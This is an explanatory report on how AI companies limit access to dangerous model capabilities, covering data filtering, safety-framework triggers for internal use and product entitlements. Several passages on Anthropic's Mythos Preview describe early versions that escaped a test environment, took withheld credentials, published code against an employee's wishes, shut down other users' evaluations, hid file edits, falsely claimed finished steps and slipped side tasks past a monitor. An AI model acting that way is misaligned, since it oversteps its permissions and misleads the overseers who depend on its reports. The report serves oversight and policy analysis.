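Other research ties parts of a model to data with different owners or permissions. *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), by Jayaraman and colleagues, extends an organisation's access rules for its records to models fine-tuned on them. *FlexOlmo* (2025) trains separate modules on different owners' data, so that users can leave a module out later. These designs suit confidential data better than dangerous skills, because a client's sales figures come from one place, while a model can learn to find software flaws from almost any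 large collection of code.

### What further training brings back

For a company with many product teams, the best argument for filtering may be that it survives ordinary fine-tuning, while refusals often do not. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, the models' knowledge of the removed biology did not increase. The same fine-tuning quickly undid a different safeguard, applied after training, that scrambled an unfiltered model's handling of the topic. Calder's search team could therefore adapt a filtered model with much less risk of accidentally undoing the lab's work.

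Someone can still teach the model the missing subject by training it on that material. This takes longer after filtering or masking than after "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Shilov and colleagues needed about seven times as much text to restore the model's knowledge of biology after masking as after unlearning.

Results for filtering vary more. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with earlier safeguards. Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage for their best token filter but only a small one for document filtering. The two teams used different models and compared filtering with different safeguards, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM only against someone with a small amount of data, and they expect that more data would restore some of the missing capability,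 even in a filtered model.

An insider would need the weights, suitable data and computing power to do this. Good data may be the hardest to get, since the harmless stand-in questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. But a frontier lab may already hold actual dangerous data, including the documents it filtered out. Calder would need to restrict access to those documents at least as tightly as to the model.

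### Why cyber skill is harder to separate than biology

Some of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon consists of specific facts that appear in relatively few documents, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering works on it. Filtering has worked less well on general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which don't depend on precise knowledge. A company can filter out much of biology without making the model worse at writing software, although the losses in medicine and chemistry showed that biology can't be cleanly separated from related subjects.

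Cyber skill also includes specific facts, such as how a famous attack worked, but finding a new flaw is mostly careful reading of code. Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a space that holds 64 characters without checking the length. A coding assistant should be able to explain why a 65-character name crashes the program, but that explanation also reveals a weakness an attacker might exploit. Filtering out every discussion of such mistakes would make the assistant much less useful to the teams that most want it.

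GRAM's cybersecurity module does not solve this problem. Its data consisted of research papers, while code in every language except Lisp stayed in the general training data. The test measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity papers, and a model could do badly on that but still be good at spotting a missing length check in code.

Anthropic's commercial models provide evidence at a much larger scale. The company deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from Claude Opus 5, according to Quartz (2026), but the model's cyber performance rose anyway. In Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 compared as follows:

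| | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Found vulnerabilities | 79.4% | 80% |
| Challenges in which it built a working exploit | 4 | 13 |

Anthropic thinks Opus 5's cyber skill probably reflects general improvement, and it has a similar explanation for Sonnet 5's weaker skills. The near-tie in finding flaws supports this. The gap in building exploits suggests that this more harmful skill might be easier to hold back, but the comparison cannot prove it because the two models differ in more than their cyber training. Withholding extra cyber training is also a much milder step than filtering all security material out of a model's training data.

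Anthropic took a more direct approach with Opus 4.7, experimenting during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, according to ITPro. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, summarises the result as a model more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but with similar cyber ability. That is consistent with partial success, but confirming it would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the reduction. Opus 4.7 could still do serious damage, as it showed when it attacked a real company during a misconfigured test.

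Anthropic therefore still relies on safeguards outside the weights. SecurityWeek reports that the company blocks Opus 5 from generating exploits and from penetration testing (attacking a system to check its defences). When Fable 5's classifiers trigger, the model's scores fall to about those of the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic, but the stronger ability remains in the model.

### Whether companies use these methods internally

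None of these sources describes a company that uses filtering, removable modules or built-in keys to give internal groups different versions of a model. Anthropic, a specialised lab, is the only company in these sources that directly addresses the newest method, GRAM. Its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will. What Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon do privately is unknown.

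Rathi and Radford say that most frontier labs do some basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer that had mentioned filtering for harmful content gave precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked. Such filtering also usually gives everyone the same model, so it does not help a company give its teams different levels of access.

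Companies have practical reasons to wait. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM would take significant effort and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid. A company would also risk an expensive training run on a guess about which topics will turn out to be dangerous.

If Calder adopted modules, it would have to decide where to store them. The simplest arrangement would put the complete model on every server and let a flag in each request switch modules on. One wrong flag could then give every contractor the virology module, much as a flag once turned off Anthropic's biological classifiers. It would be safer to store each module as a separate file with its own entitlements and load it only on machines that serve approved users. Teams that fine-tune the model would receive weights with the modules deleted, not just switched off.

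Testers would have to check combinations as well as single modules, since a model with both virology and nuclear physics switched on might do things that neither module allows by itself. Four modules have 16 possible combinations, but ten have 1,024. Calder could avoid most of this testing by approving only the few combinations that somebody needs.

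## Safety review before a model is used internally

Companies should decide whether to approve a new model version, including a new combination of modules, based on what testers find when they try it. Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the steps they will take if a model has one. They wrote these frameworks mainly for public releases, and the frameworks differ on whether a model also needs a review before the company's own staff can use it.

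### How a threshold leads to a review

Suppose Calder is worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A typical framework would involve these steps:

1. Specialists describe how the harm could happen. For example, a person with an ordinary science degree might use the model's advice to grow a known pathogen.
2. They set a capability threshold, the lowest level of ability at which this becomes realistic.
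3. Testers measure the model against the threshold. They give it tools and plenty of computing time, because a determined user might do the same.
4. If the model is close to the threshold, an earlier warning level gives Calder time to prepare.
5. If the model has reached the threshold, staff add safeguards and estimate the remaining risk.
6. Someone with authority accepts that risk or blocks the model.

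Some event has to start this process, such as the end of training, the first use by staff or a planned launch. If only a planned launch starts it, thousands of employees could use a model for months before anyone tests it properly, and a model that Calder never launches might skip the process.

### Google's separate rules for misuse and AI research

Google requires its fullest test, a "critical capability assessment", before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. Starting to use a model internally does not by itself require this assessment. Google also runs lighter checks when a version finishes post-training, so staff who use an unreleased model may have some test results to go on.

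If a model reaches a threshold for misuse (weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation), Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company. Google explicitly exempts internal deployment from this requirement. For the AI research and misalignment thresholds, the rule also covers "high-risk internal deployment", which Google defines as use by employees that could enable a severe threat scenario. Its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. At the higher thresholds, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google must protect the model's weights in every case.

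In a footnote, Google explains the difference only by saying that different deployments could lead to severe harm in each category. Presumably, the reasoning is that someone who wants to build a weapon is far more likely to be a member of the public than an employee, whereas a model that sabotages AI research would do so inside the company, where the research takes place.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this reasoning holds. Suppose Calder has 100,000 employees and 500 million users, and one person in 10 million would use a model to attempt a biological attack. Calder should then expect 50 such people among its users and 0.01 among its staff, so it is right to worry about the public first. But suppose the public version's safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, while staff use a version without safeguards. Calder should then expect 0.05 unblocked attackers among the public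 and 0.01 among its staff. Employees would account for a sixth of the remaining risk, despite being 0.02 per cent of the people with access. Calder could easily remove most of the risk from employees by leaving the classifiers on for everyone who has no reason to turn them off.

Google's definitions also don't clearly cover contractors, such as an agency worker who rates a model's answers in a Google system. Google defines an internal deployment as one restricted to its employees, and an external deployment as a release to entities outside the company. If it counts such workers as external, the stricter rules apply, but Google may still skip the full assessment for a small private release if its reviewers accept the risk. This group can be large, as Anthropic's contractor platforms have 50,000 people on them.

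A more serious weakness is that misuse and misalignment are hard to separate in practice. In the 2026 cyber incidents, models attacked real companies even though no employee wanted them to. Under Google's rules, a model that had reached only the cyber threshold could work on the company's own network without this review. Google says it may take stricter measures than the framework requires because of other security considerations, so it may well protect such a model anyway.

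One of Google's newer thresholds should cover some of these cases. It applies when a model is good enough at understanding its situation and getting around basic oversight that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. Google then carries out periodic risk assessments that include high-risk internal use. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes before acting.

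A model reaches the lower threshold for AI research if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster as a result. Staff must already have used the model for research before this can happen, so a review that waits for the threshold comes too late to prevent that use. Google's warning levels may partly solve this problem. The higher threshold is easier to test in advance because it concerns whether a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

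Google also does not specify who decides. It refers to "the appropriate governance function" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a mostly favourable review by a researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises Google for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. This gap matters more for internal use than for a launch, because no customers or outside researchers are there to notice a bad decision.

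### What triggers a review at other companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. The table uses the versions in force at that time for OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI. These companies may have changed their rules since then. For Google and Anthropic, the table uses the 2026 versions.

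| Company | Trigger | Who reviews or decides | Timing | Effect on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Model reaches a threshold | An unnamed governance function | Before external release, and before some internal uses | Covers high-risk uses at the AI research and misalignment thresholds |
| Anthropic | Internal model poses significantly more misalignment or automated-research risk than those already analysed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Published within 30 days of that finding | Covers internal models, but the analysis may come after use begins |
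| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability | Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides | High: before deployment. Critical: during development | Critical models need safeguards even if OpenAI never releases them |
| Microsoft | High or critical risk in a tracked capability | Executives responsible for AI governance | During training and before release | Can halt development |
| Meta | High or critical risk | A leadership team | During development and before release | Limits who has access, and halts development if a critical risk cannot be mitigated |
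| Amazon | Model crosses a critical capability threshold | Senior leadership | During training and before release | Has conditions for halting deployment but not development |
| xAI | Model fails numerical tests | Designated "risk owners" | No set schedule | Has conditions for halting deployment but not development |

OpenAI's framework comes closest to a trigger that does not depend on release plans, and it also covers significant agents deployed only internally. But its threshold for the Critical level is very high. In biology, a model reaches that level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. A model that helps a novice make a known weapon reaches only the High level, where OpenAI requires security controls during development but can delay other safeguards until deployment.

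In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* mentioned that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Under the rules that METR quoted, a model at that level would also need safeguards inside OpenAI. Slowing the release would not protect anyone from what the model did during internal use.

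Microsoft and Meta both provide for halting development, but that doesn't replace a review of internal use. Calder could stop training a model and still let thousands of people use the last snapshot. Meta's limits on who can use a high-risk model are more directly relevant, but they depend on someone discovering the risk before the model spreads further.

Anthropic explicitly includes internal models, but its 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis begins only when the company determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, not when staff start using it. Under the same rule, Calder could start using a model on 1 March, make that determination on 1 April and publish its analysis on 1 May. In its regular risk reports, Anthropic must also explain any decisions to deploy such models between reports and say whether those decisions still look reasonable, which makes a bad decision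 harder to hide but does not prevent it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer implements the company's policy and approves relevant deployment decisions. This approval could come before internal use. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

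### METR's case for earlier testing

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued against waiting until a model's release to test it. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model itself might pursue an unintended goal. Cars, by contrast, mainly endanger the people who use them, so companies crash-test them before selling them. Testing a model after months of internal use cannot prevent harm during those months.

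METR compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before they have a finished product. It adds that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but the risk of theft remains as long as the company keeps the weights. METR would ideally have companies forecast a model's abilities before training it, and at a minimum wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It still considers testing before public release necessary.

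OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, which confirms that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. Earlier testing would not have prevented the attack without a secure place to run the tests. There is less evidence that employees misuse unreleased models, because none of the known insider cases at Google and OpenAI involved such misuse.

METR also argues persuasively that the public has a right to know about powerful models so that people can prepare for them. For example, people can be more sceptical of photographs if they know that a company has an image generator that can produce convincing ones of any scene. But publishing every detail could help thieves, and METR accepts that secrecy provides some protection. A company could reduce this conflict by disclosing that it has a dangerous capability and how it limits access, without explaining how it built the model.

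### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented review of this kind took place at Anthropic in February 2026. With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early signs from Mythos Preview were strong enough that, for 24 hours, Anthropic instead limited the model to a small testing group and kept it out of internal tools that let it act as an agent, such as Claude Code.

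Teams from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen sets of tests. These included:

- an automated audit of the model's behaviour, with another version that suppressed its awareness of being tested
- checks on whether it could evade safeguards or would deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities
- a replay of a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents
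- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal model weights or important cryptographic keys

The model refused to help with the thefts. The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they did find warning signs. The snapshot was better than its predecessor at carrying out a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had not. After research leaders reviewed the results, Anthropic made the model available for internal use on 24 February.

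The most worrying behaviour appeared later. Early versions did the following during internal use and testing:

- One version escaped from a test environment, as a simulated user had asked, and gained broad internet access. It then posted details of its method on several public websites, which nobody had requested.
- One published internal code on a public page against the wishes of the employee it was working for.
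- When a researcher asked one to stop a single evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations belonging to every user.
- Some versions searched computer memory for login details and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.
- One edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history.

None of this amounted to a full escape. In the test-environment case, the model did not show that it could reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems. But Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, roughly one every day or two if spread over the six weeks before the announcement. It admits that when it first deployed these versions internally, it did not know how much of this risk they posed.

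Internal use of the model clearly spread faster than the evidence justified. The review could only check for obvious signs that the model was working against Anthropic, and its conclusion still looks correct. Anthropic believes the later incidents were reckless attempts to finish tasks, not part of a hidden plan. But a model can do serious damage without a hidden plan, and a day of tests could not show that it was safe to let this one work for hours on networked computers with access to valuable systems.

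Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. That was much shorter than GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI, but by then staff already used the model widely for research, training, security and safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to attempt most of the harmful actions Anthropic was assessing. The company also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged these errors tolerable for this model but said the same standard would be inadequate for more capable ones.

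Outside review was further behind. The February 2026 risk report covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, so METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not apply to the stronger model. METR was still reviewing the report as it stood on 27 April, when Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for two months.

The policy in force from 24 February, the day internal use of Mythos Preview began, required risk reports to cover some internal models. A model had to be included if Anthropic had determined that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Whether leaving out Mythos Preview broke that rule depends on when Anthropic determined this. A rule that applied from the first day of internal use would have avoided the ambiguity.

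### Why companies also need internal use

Anthropic's experience also supports the companies' main argument for early internal use, that it reveals faults tests miss. Anthropic found that its automated auditor had difficulty imitating very long work sessions. Many of the worst behaviours were also rare, so testers needed a large number of examples to see them. Limiting the model to a small group made the test safer but reduced the variety of tasks.

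The chance of seeing a rare fault grows with the number of sessions, just as the chance of having at least one abuser grows with the number of people who have access. Anthropic estimates that early versions of Mythos Preview tried to conceal forbidden actions in fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, or 1 in 100,000. For a fault with exactly that rate, the results are:

| Sessions | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
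|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

If 5,000 people at Calder each ran 20 agent sessions a day, they would reach 300,000 sessions in three days, while a group of 50 would need 300 days. People would therefore find rare faults much faster with wide use, but only after the faults happen. If a monitor missed half of the faults, finding them would take twice as many sessions, and the missed faults could still cause damage.

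Between a brief test and unrestricted use, Calder could let many people try the model on ordinary tasks while denying it live passwords, open internet access and the ability to delete anything without a backup. It could then add these permissions one at a time as evidence accumulates. This would probably work better than starting with 50 people and giving the model every permission, because a group that small is unlikely to find rare faults, and the model would still have access to everything it could damage.

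In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) propose that companies deploy models in stages, monitor them as they work and authorise them repeatedly, instead of relying mainly on one evaluation beforehand. They add that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, so even a longer review could give false reassurance.

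All these plans depend on good monitoring. thezvi agrees that properly monitored internal use is valuable but doubts that Anthropic would notice every serious problem, given how late it found the cyber incidents it disclosed in July. Anthropic used what it learned from Mythos Preview to adjust the model's training, and reports much better behaviour in the final version. It also plans to repeat the review for future models, with trial runs on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

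### Model 2 and models that never leave the company

Anthropic has since used an even stronger model internally, called "Model 2" in its August 2026 risk report, without planning to release it. According to Axios, staff used both Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

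Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release, as The Next Web reported. How much this matters depends partly on how much stronger the model is, and Anthropic's measurements give a mixed picture:

| Measure | Result for Model 2 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index | About 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with wide error bars |
| Test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers | 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview |
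| Staff experience | Noticeable improvement on many internal tasks |

thezvi equates 1.5 points on the index with about a month of progress but suspects that this understates the model's value for internal work. The research test supports that suspicion, although it is probably noisy, since the newer Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It also says it is less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in ability.

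The full set of tests might therefore have added little to the estimate of Model 2's capability, but it could still have revealed faults in the model's behavior, such as taking reckless shortcuts. Such faults matter even if the model is only slightly stronger than Mythos 5, because by then Claude models were writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems.

Anthropic staff used Model 2 heavily before it went through the full release tests, but it did receive some review. Anthropic included it in a risk report covering the situation up to 15 July, and the public learned of it on 14 August. None of the three accounts gives the date on which staff began using Model 2 or mentions whether it went through a 24-hour review like the one for Mythos Preview, so outsiders cannot tell how much internal use came before testing.

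Most safety reviews start when a model is released, so more models could miss review if companies keep more of their best ones internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Keeping a model internal would prevent customers from using it to harm the public, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that doing so "doesn't make it safe".

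There is much less evidence about multi-product companies. Google has published a rule for high-risk internal deployments, but none of these sources describes Google applying it, delaying a model or refusing permission. Nor do they describe any reviews of internal use at Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI. The best-known dispute about early access at such a company, Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, concerned users outside the company. The lack of reported internal failures may mean that these companies control access well, or that they disclose less than Anthropic.

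Safety reviews would be easier to compare if companies published when internal use of each model began, which tests they ran before then, how many people had access and what permissions the model had. None of these facts would help anyone steal the weights. Competitors might learn something from the exact number of users, but a rough range would be enough for the comparison.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

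In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future AI more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment and a small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then repeat the process.

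Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that Claude might reach a critical level of capability six generations after this process starts. Six waits would add 84 days in total, or less if the company could do other useful work during them. This is a strong objection to the wait as a way to slow development, since governments and safety researchers would gain less than three months.

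The wait could be more useful as time for a review. It is 14 times as long as the one for Mythos Preview, and testers could use it to run long agent sessions and fix faulty tests. But the promise restricts only capabilities research. It requires no particular test, and staff could still use the model immediately for safety research, ordinary product code or the company's cyber defences. Many of the incidents with Mythos Preview arose from everyday technical work that such a rule might not cover.

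The start of the 14 days also needs a clear definition. Anthropic gave staff early versions of Mythos Preview while it was still adjusting the model's training. If the 14 days begin only when training ends, the company would need a separate rule for versions used before then. Without one, researchers could use an unfinished version freely and then lose access when training ended.

The wait would be hard to enforce even with a clear start date. Suppose a Calder engineer asks a new model to speed up a data-loading program. The program might serve a shopping site now and later help train the next frontier model. Calder could block direct access to the new model from its training systems for 14 days, but someone would have to check where any shared code the model had worked on was being used.

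## Passing models to product groups and partner companies

At a multi-product company, the natural place for software to enforce a rule such as Anthropic's 14-day wait is the shared serving platform, where most products get their models. Which products may call a version is a separate decision from clearing it for internal use, and each product has its own users and its own ways for a dangerous answer to get out. Most of the public evidence comes from Microsoft and Google and covers launches and disputes much better than how their platforms grant permission, so the mechanics described below are Calder's.

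### From request to withdrawal

Suppose Calder's cloud division wants to sell a code scanner that uses the lab's flaw-finding model. The scanner team sends the lab a request that gives the version's fingerprint from the registry, describes the feature and estimates how many people will use it. The lab should probably ask first whether a weaker model would do. If not, it approves an entitlement, which the platform stores:

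| Field | The scanner's entitlement |
|---|---|
| Version | One fingerprint, with no automatic move to newer versions |
| Purpose | Finding and fixing flaws in code that the customer controls |
| Users | 40 developers now, customers after a launch review |
| Safeguards | Cyber classifier on, no free-form questions, no working exploits in answers |
| Volume | 200,000 requests a day |
| End date | 90 days after approval, unless the lab renews it |

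The first row matters because product teams usually like to receive improvements automatically. If the platform switched to the lab's next model without notice, the scanner would gain abilities that nobody had approved for it.

Safeguards designed for a code scanner may not be enough for a chatbot built on the same model. The scanner can be limited to accepting code and returning the location of a flaw and a suggested fix, while the chatbot has to handle any question. A product can also make a model more dangerous. A model that seems harmless in a chat window can do more damage in an email product that lets it send messages.

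For that reason, a launch review has to test the finished product as well as the model. Microsoft said in a 2023 policy update for the UK AI Safety Summit that it reviewed the model first, then separately reviewed the model as deployed in a product, where staff could add safeguards and measure their effect. For Bing Chat, a chatbot that ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-4, the safeguards included content filters, standing instructions, a limit on session length and a gradual release. Microsoft also said it updated its measurements each time the product changed, which is good practice because a single new feature can invalidate an earlier review. This account is three years old and comes from the company itself.

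Perfil's *Google retrasa el lanzamiento de Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, attributes frequent delays at Google to the many groups that take part in each launch, because the company is trying to put its models into Search, Maps, YouTube and many other products. Those groups presumably need to try a model before it launches. If so, the number of people with early access grows with the number of products, a problem that specialised labs have on a much smaller scale.

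Withdrawal is quick only if the platform grants permission for short periods. If the scanner's servers renew their credentials once a day, the lab may have to wait 24 hours for a withdrawal to take full effect. Renewing every ten minutes cuts the longest wait to ten minutes. For 2,000 servers, that means 288,000 renewals a day, or about three a second, which is a trivial load. Keeping the product running after a withdrawal is harder. If the scanner has no approved model to fall back on, paying customers lose the service, so managers will hesitate to withdraw permission. Calder could make each team rehearse the move to a fallback model before launch.

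### The confused deputy

The platform can check the scanner's credentials correctly and still let the wrong person reach the model. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

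Calder could make the same mistake with two products. Its email assistant, which every employee can use, sends attachments to the scanner to check for malicious code. Suppose a sales employee attaches a rival's program and asks how to break into it. Neither the employee nor the email assistant has an entitlement to the flaw-finding model, but the scanner does. The scanner forwards the request under its own name, so the platform approves it and the log shows an ordinary scan.

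The remedy is to make the original requester's identity travel with the request:

1. When the employee signs in, Calder's login service issues a signed token that names the employee and expires within minutes.
2. The email assistant adds its own name and passes the token to the scanner.
3. The scanner adds its name and passes everything to the platform.
4. The platform verifies the signatures, so that no product in the chain can invent or remove a name, and looks up what each party may use.

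As with an agent acting for an employee, the request can then reach only the models that everyone in the chain may use. If the employee and the email assistant may use only the general model, while the scanner may use both, the result is

{general} ∩ {general} ∩ {general, flaw-finding} = {general}.

The platform should refuse any request without a token. Scheduled jobs run without a user present, so the platform should assign each one a named owner and apply that owner's permissions.

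If this rule had no exceptions, customers couldn't use the scanner, because they aren't entitled to use the flaw-finding model either. Calder wants them to benefit from the model in a limited way, much as Claude Security gives Anthropic's customers some of the ability of Mythos 5.1. The platform therefore needs two separate permissions, one to query the model directly and one to have the scanner check code that the user controls. Customers get only the second and the sales employee gets neither, so the platform can distinguish a customer's scan from a request that came through the email assistant.

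Stored answers can bypass the platform's permission checks. To save money, a product may keep an answer and show it to the next person who asks the same question. If only the first person had permission, the second still gets the answer, and the platform can't check their permission because the product makes no new call to the model. To prevent this, the product would have to store the required permission with each answer and check it again before showing the answer.

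Google already does something similar with customers' data. According to its infrastructure security overview, when Gmail needs a user's address book, it gets a short-lived ticket for that user from a central identity service and passes it to the contacts service. Google also hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to audit Private AI Compute, its system for processing users' data privately (NCC Group, 2025). The audit covered attestation, in which machines prove what software they are running, between the servers that receive requests and those that run models. It also covered the lists that control where the system can send data, though NCC Group noted limits in its coverage of several of these components. Google therefore has the parts it would need, but it built them for privacy, and there is no public evidence that it uses them to keep a dangerous model away from one of its own products.

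### Who could use Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026, Google announced its most powerful model but held it back from the public (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as a model for coding, business work and cyber defence that would arrive soon. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that the first users were a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence, and that subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would follow once the company thought the model robust enough. Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, ending the restriction after 13 days.

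Some Google employees were using the model before the public could. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that staff found its everyday performance weaker than its test scores. *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* (鲍), a Chinese account of the same report, specifies that the doubts came from people with direct access and mainly concerned coding. Other employees disagreed, and Google called the criticism inaccurate. Staff were apparently doing ordinary programming with a model that Google was withholding from customers for safety reasons. That fits Google's framework, which exempts internal use from its rule on misuse. It may also be reasonable, since Google knows who its employees are and can log what they do, but the reports don't state how many people used the model or whether the cyber safeguards were on.

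By 10 October, staff also had a newer model. 杨 (2026), in *编程体验接近Opus 5.5？*, summarises a Business Insider report that Google had connected a Gemini 4 version called Carbon to Jetski, its internal coding platform. Some employees compared Carbon to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though one said it needed more testing. So for at least three days, some Google staff could use a model that was possibly stronger than the one the public was still waiting for.

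The same report describes model names that could make an entitlement ambiguous. Google had tested several versions under the internal names Argon, Barium and Carbon, and according to an internal document, it chose "Barium-B" for release under the public name Argon. An engineer with an entitlement to "Argon" might therefore have reached either of two models, depending on whether the system used internal or public names. Staff also labeled new Gemini updates "Next", so an entitlement to "Next" would let its holder move to each new version without another decision. No one has reported that Google's permissions work this way, but tying each entitlement to a fingerprint of the model's weights would prevent both problems.

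It is unclear which products could call Argon during those 13 days. Search, Maps, Gmail and Chrome all depend on Gemini models, and each has more than a billion users, as 鲍 notes, but none of these reports names any of them as an early user of Argon. Google discloses more about models already on sale. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists the products that use that version. A similar list for a restricted model would help outsiders judge how far it had spread.

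### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

When two companies share a model, neither can restrict access through its own entitlements alone, because each may control a different step. Microsoft provided the computing power OpenAI used to train its models, and put those models into its own products. To manage this, the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says they established the board's processes in 2021, well before any regulation required them.

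Microsoft said in 2023 that the board's job was to review models that crossed capability thresholds the two companies had agreed on. The review was supposed to happen "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment" and included work to discover what a model could do. Teams from both companies prepared detailed documents for it on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, but did not mention India in its description of the board.

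The New York Times made the episode public in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said the board learned of the test through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

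Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor" of the safety board approved it. The word "predecessor" is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam adds that, after the investigation appeared, Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4.

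| Point | Who asserts it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bing in India ran GPT-4 in 2022 | Kokotajlo, New Yorker | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
| The joint board had not approved the test | Kokotajlo (second-hand), New Yorker | Shaw disputed this in 2024 |
| OpenAI advised against the test | New Yorker | No reply from Microsoft in Madhyamam's account |
| The joint board did not stop the wider rollout | Kokotajlo | Shaw disputed Kokotajlo's account |

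The confirmation settles the first point. It also makes the second much more believable, because Shaw based his denial on the claim that the test had not used GPT-4, which left nothing to approve. The other two points depend on accounts that outsiders cannot check.

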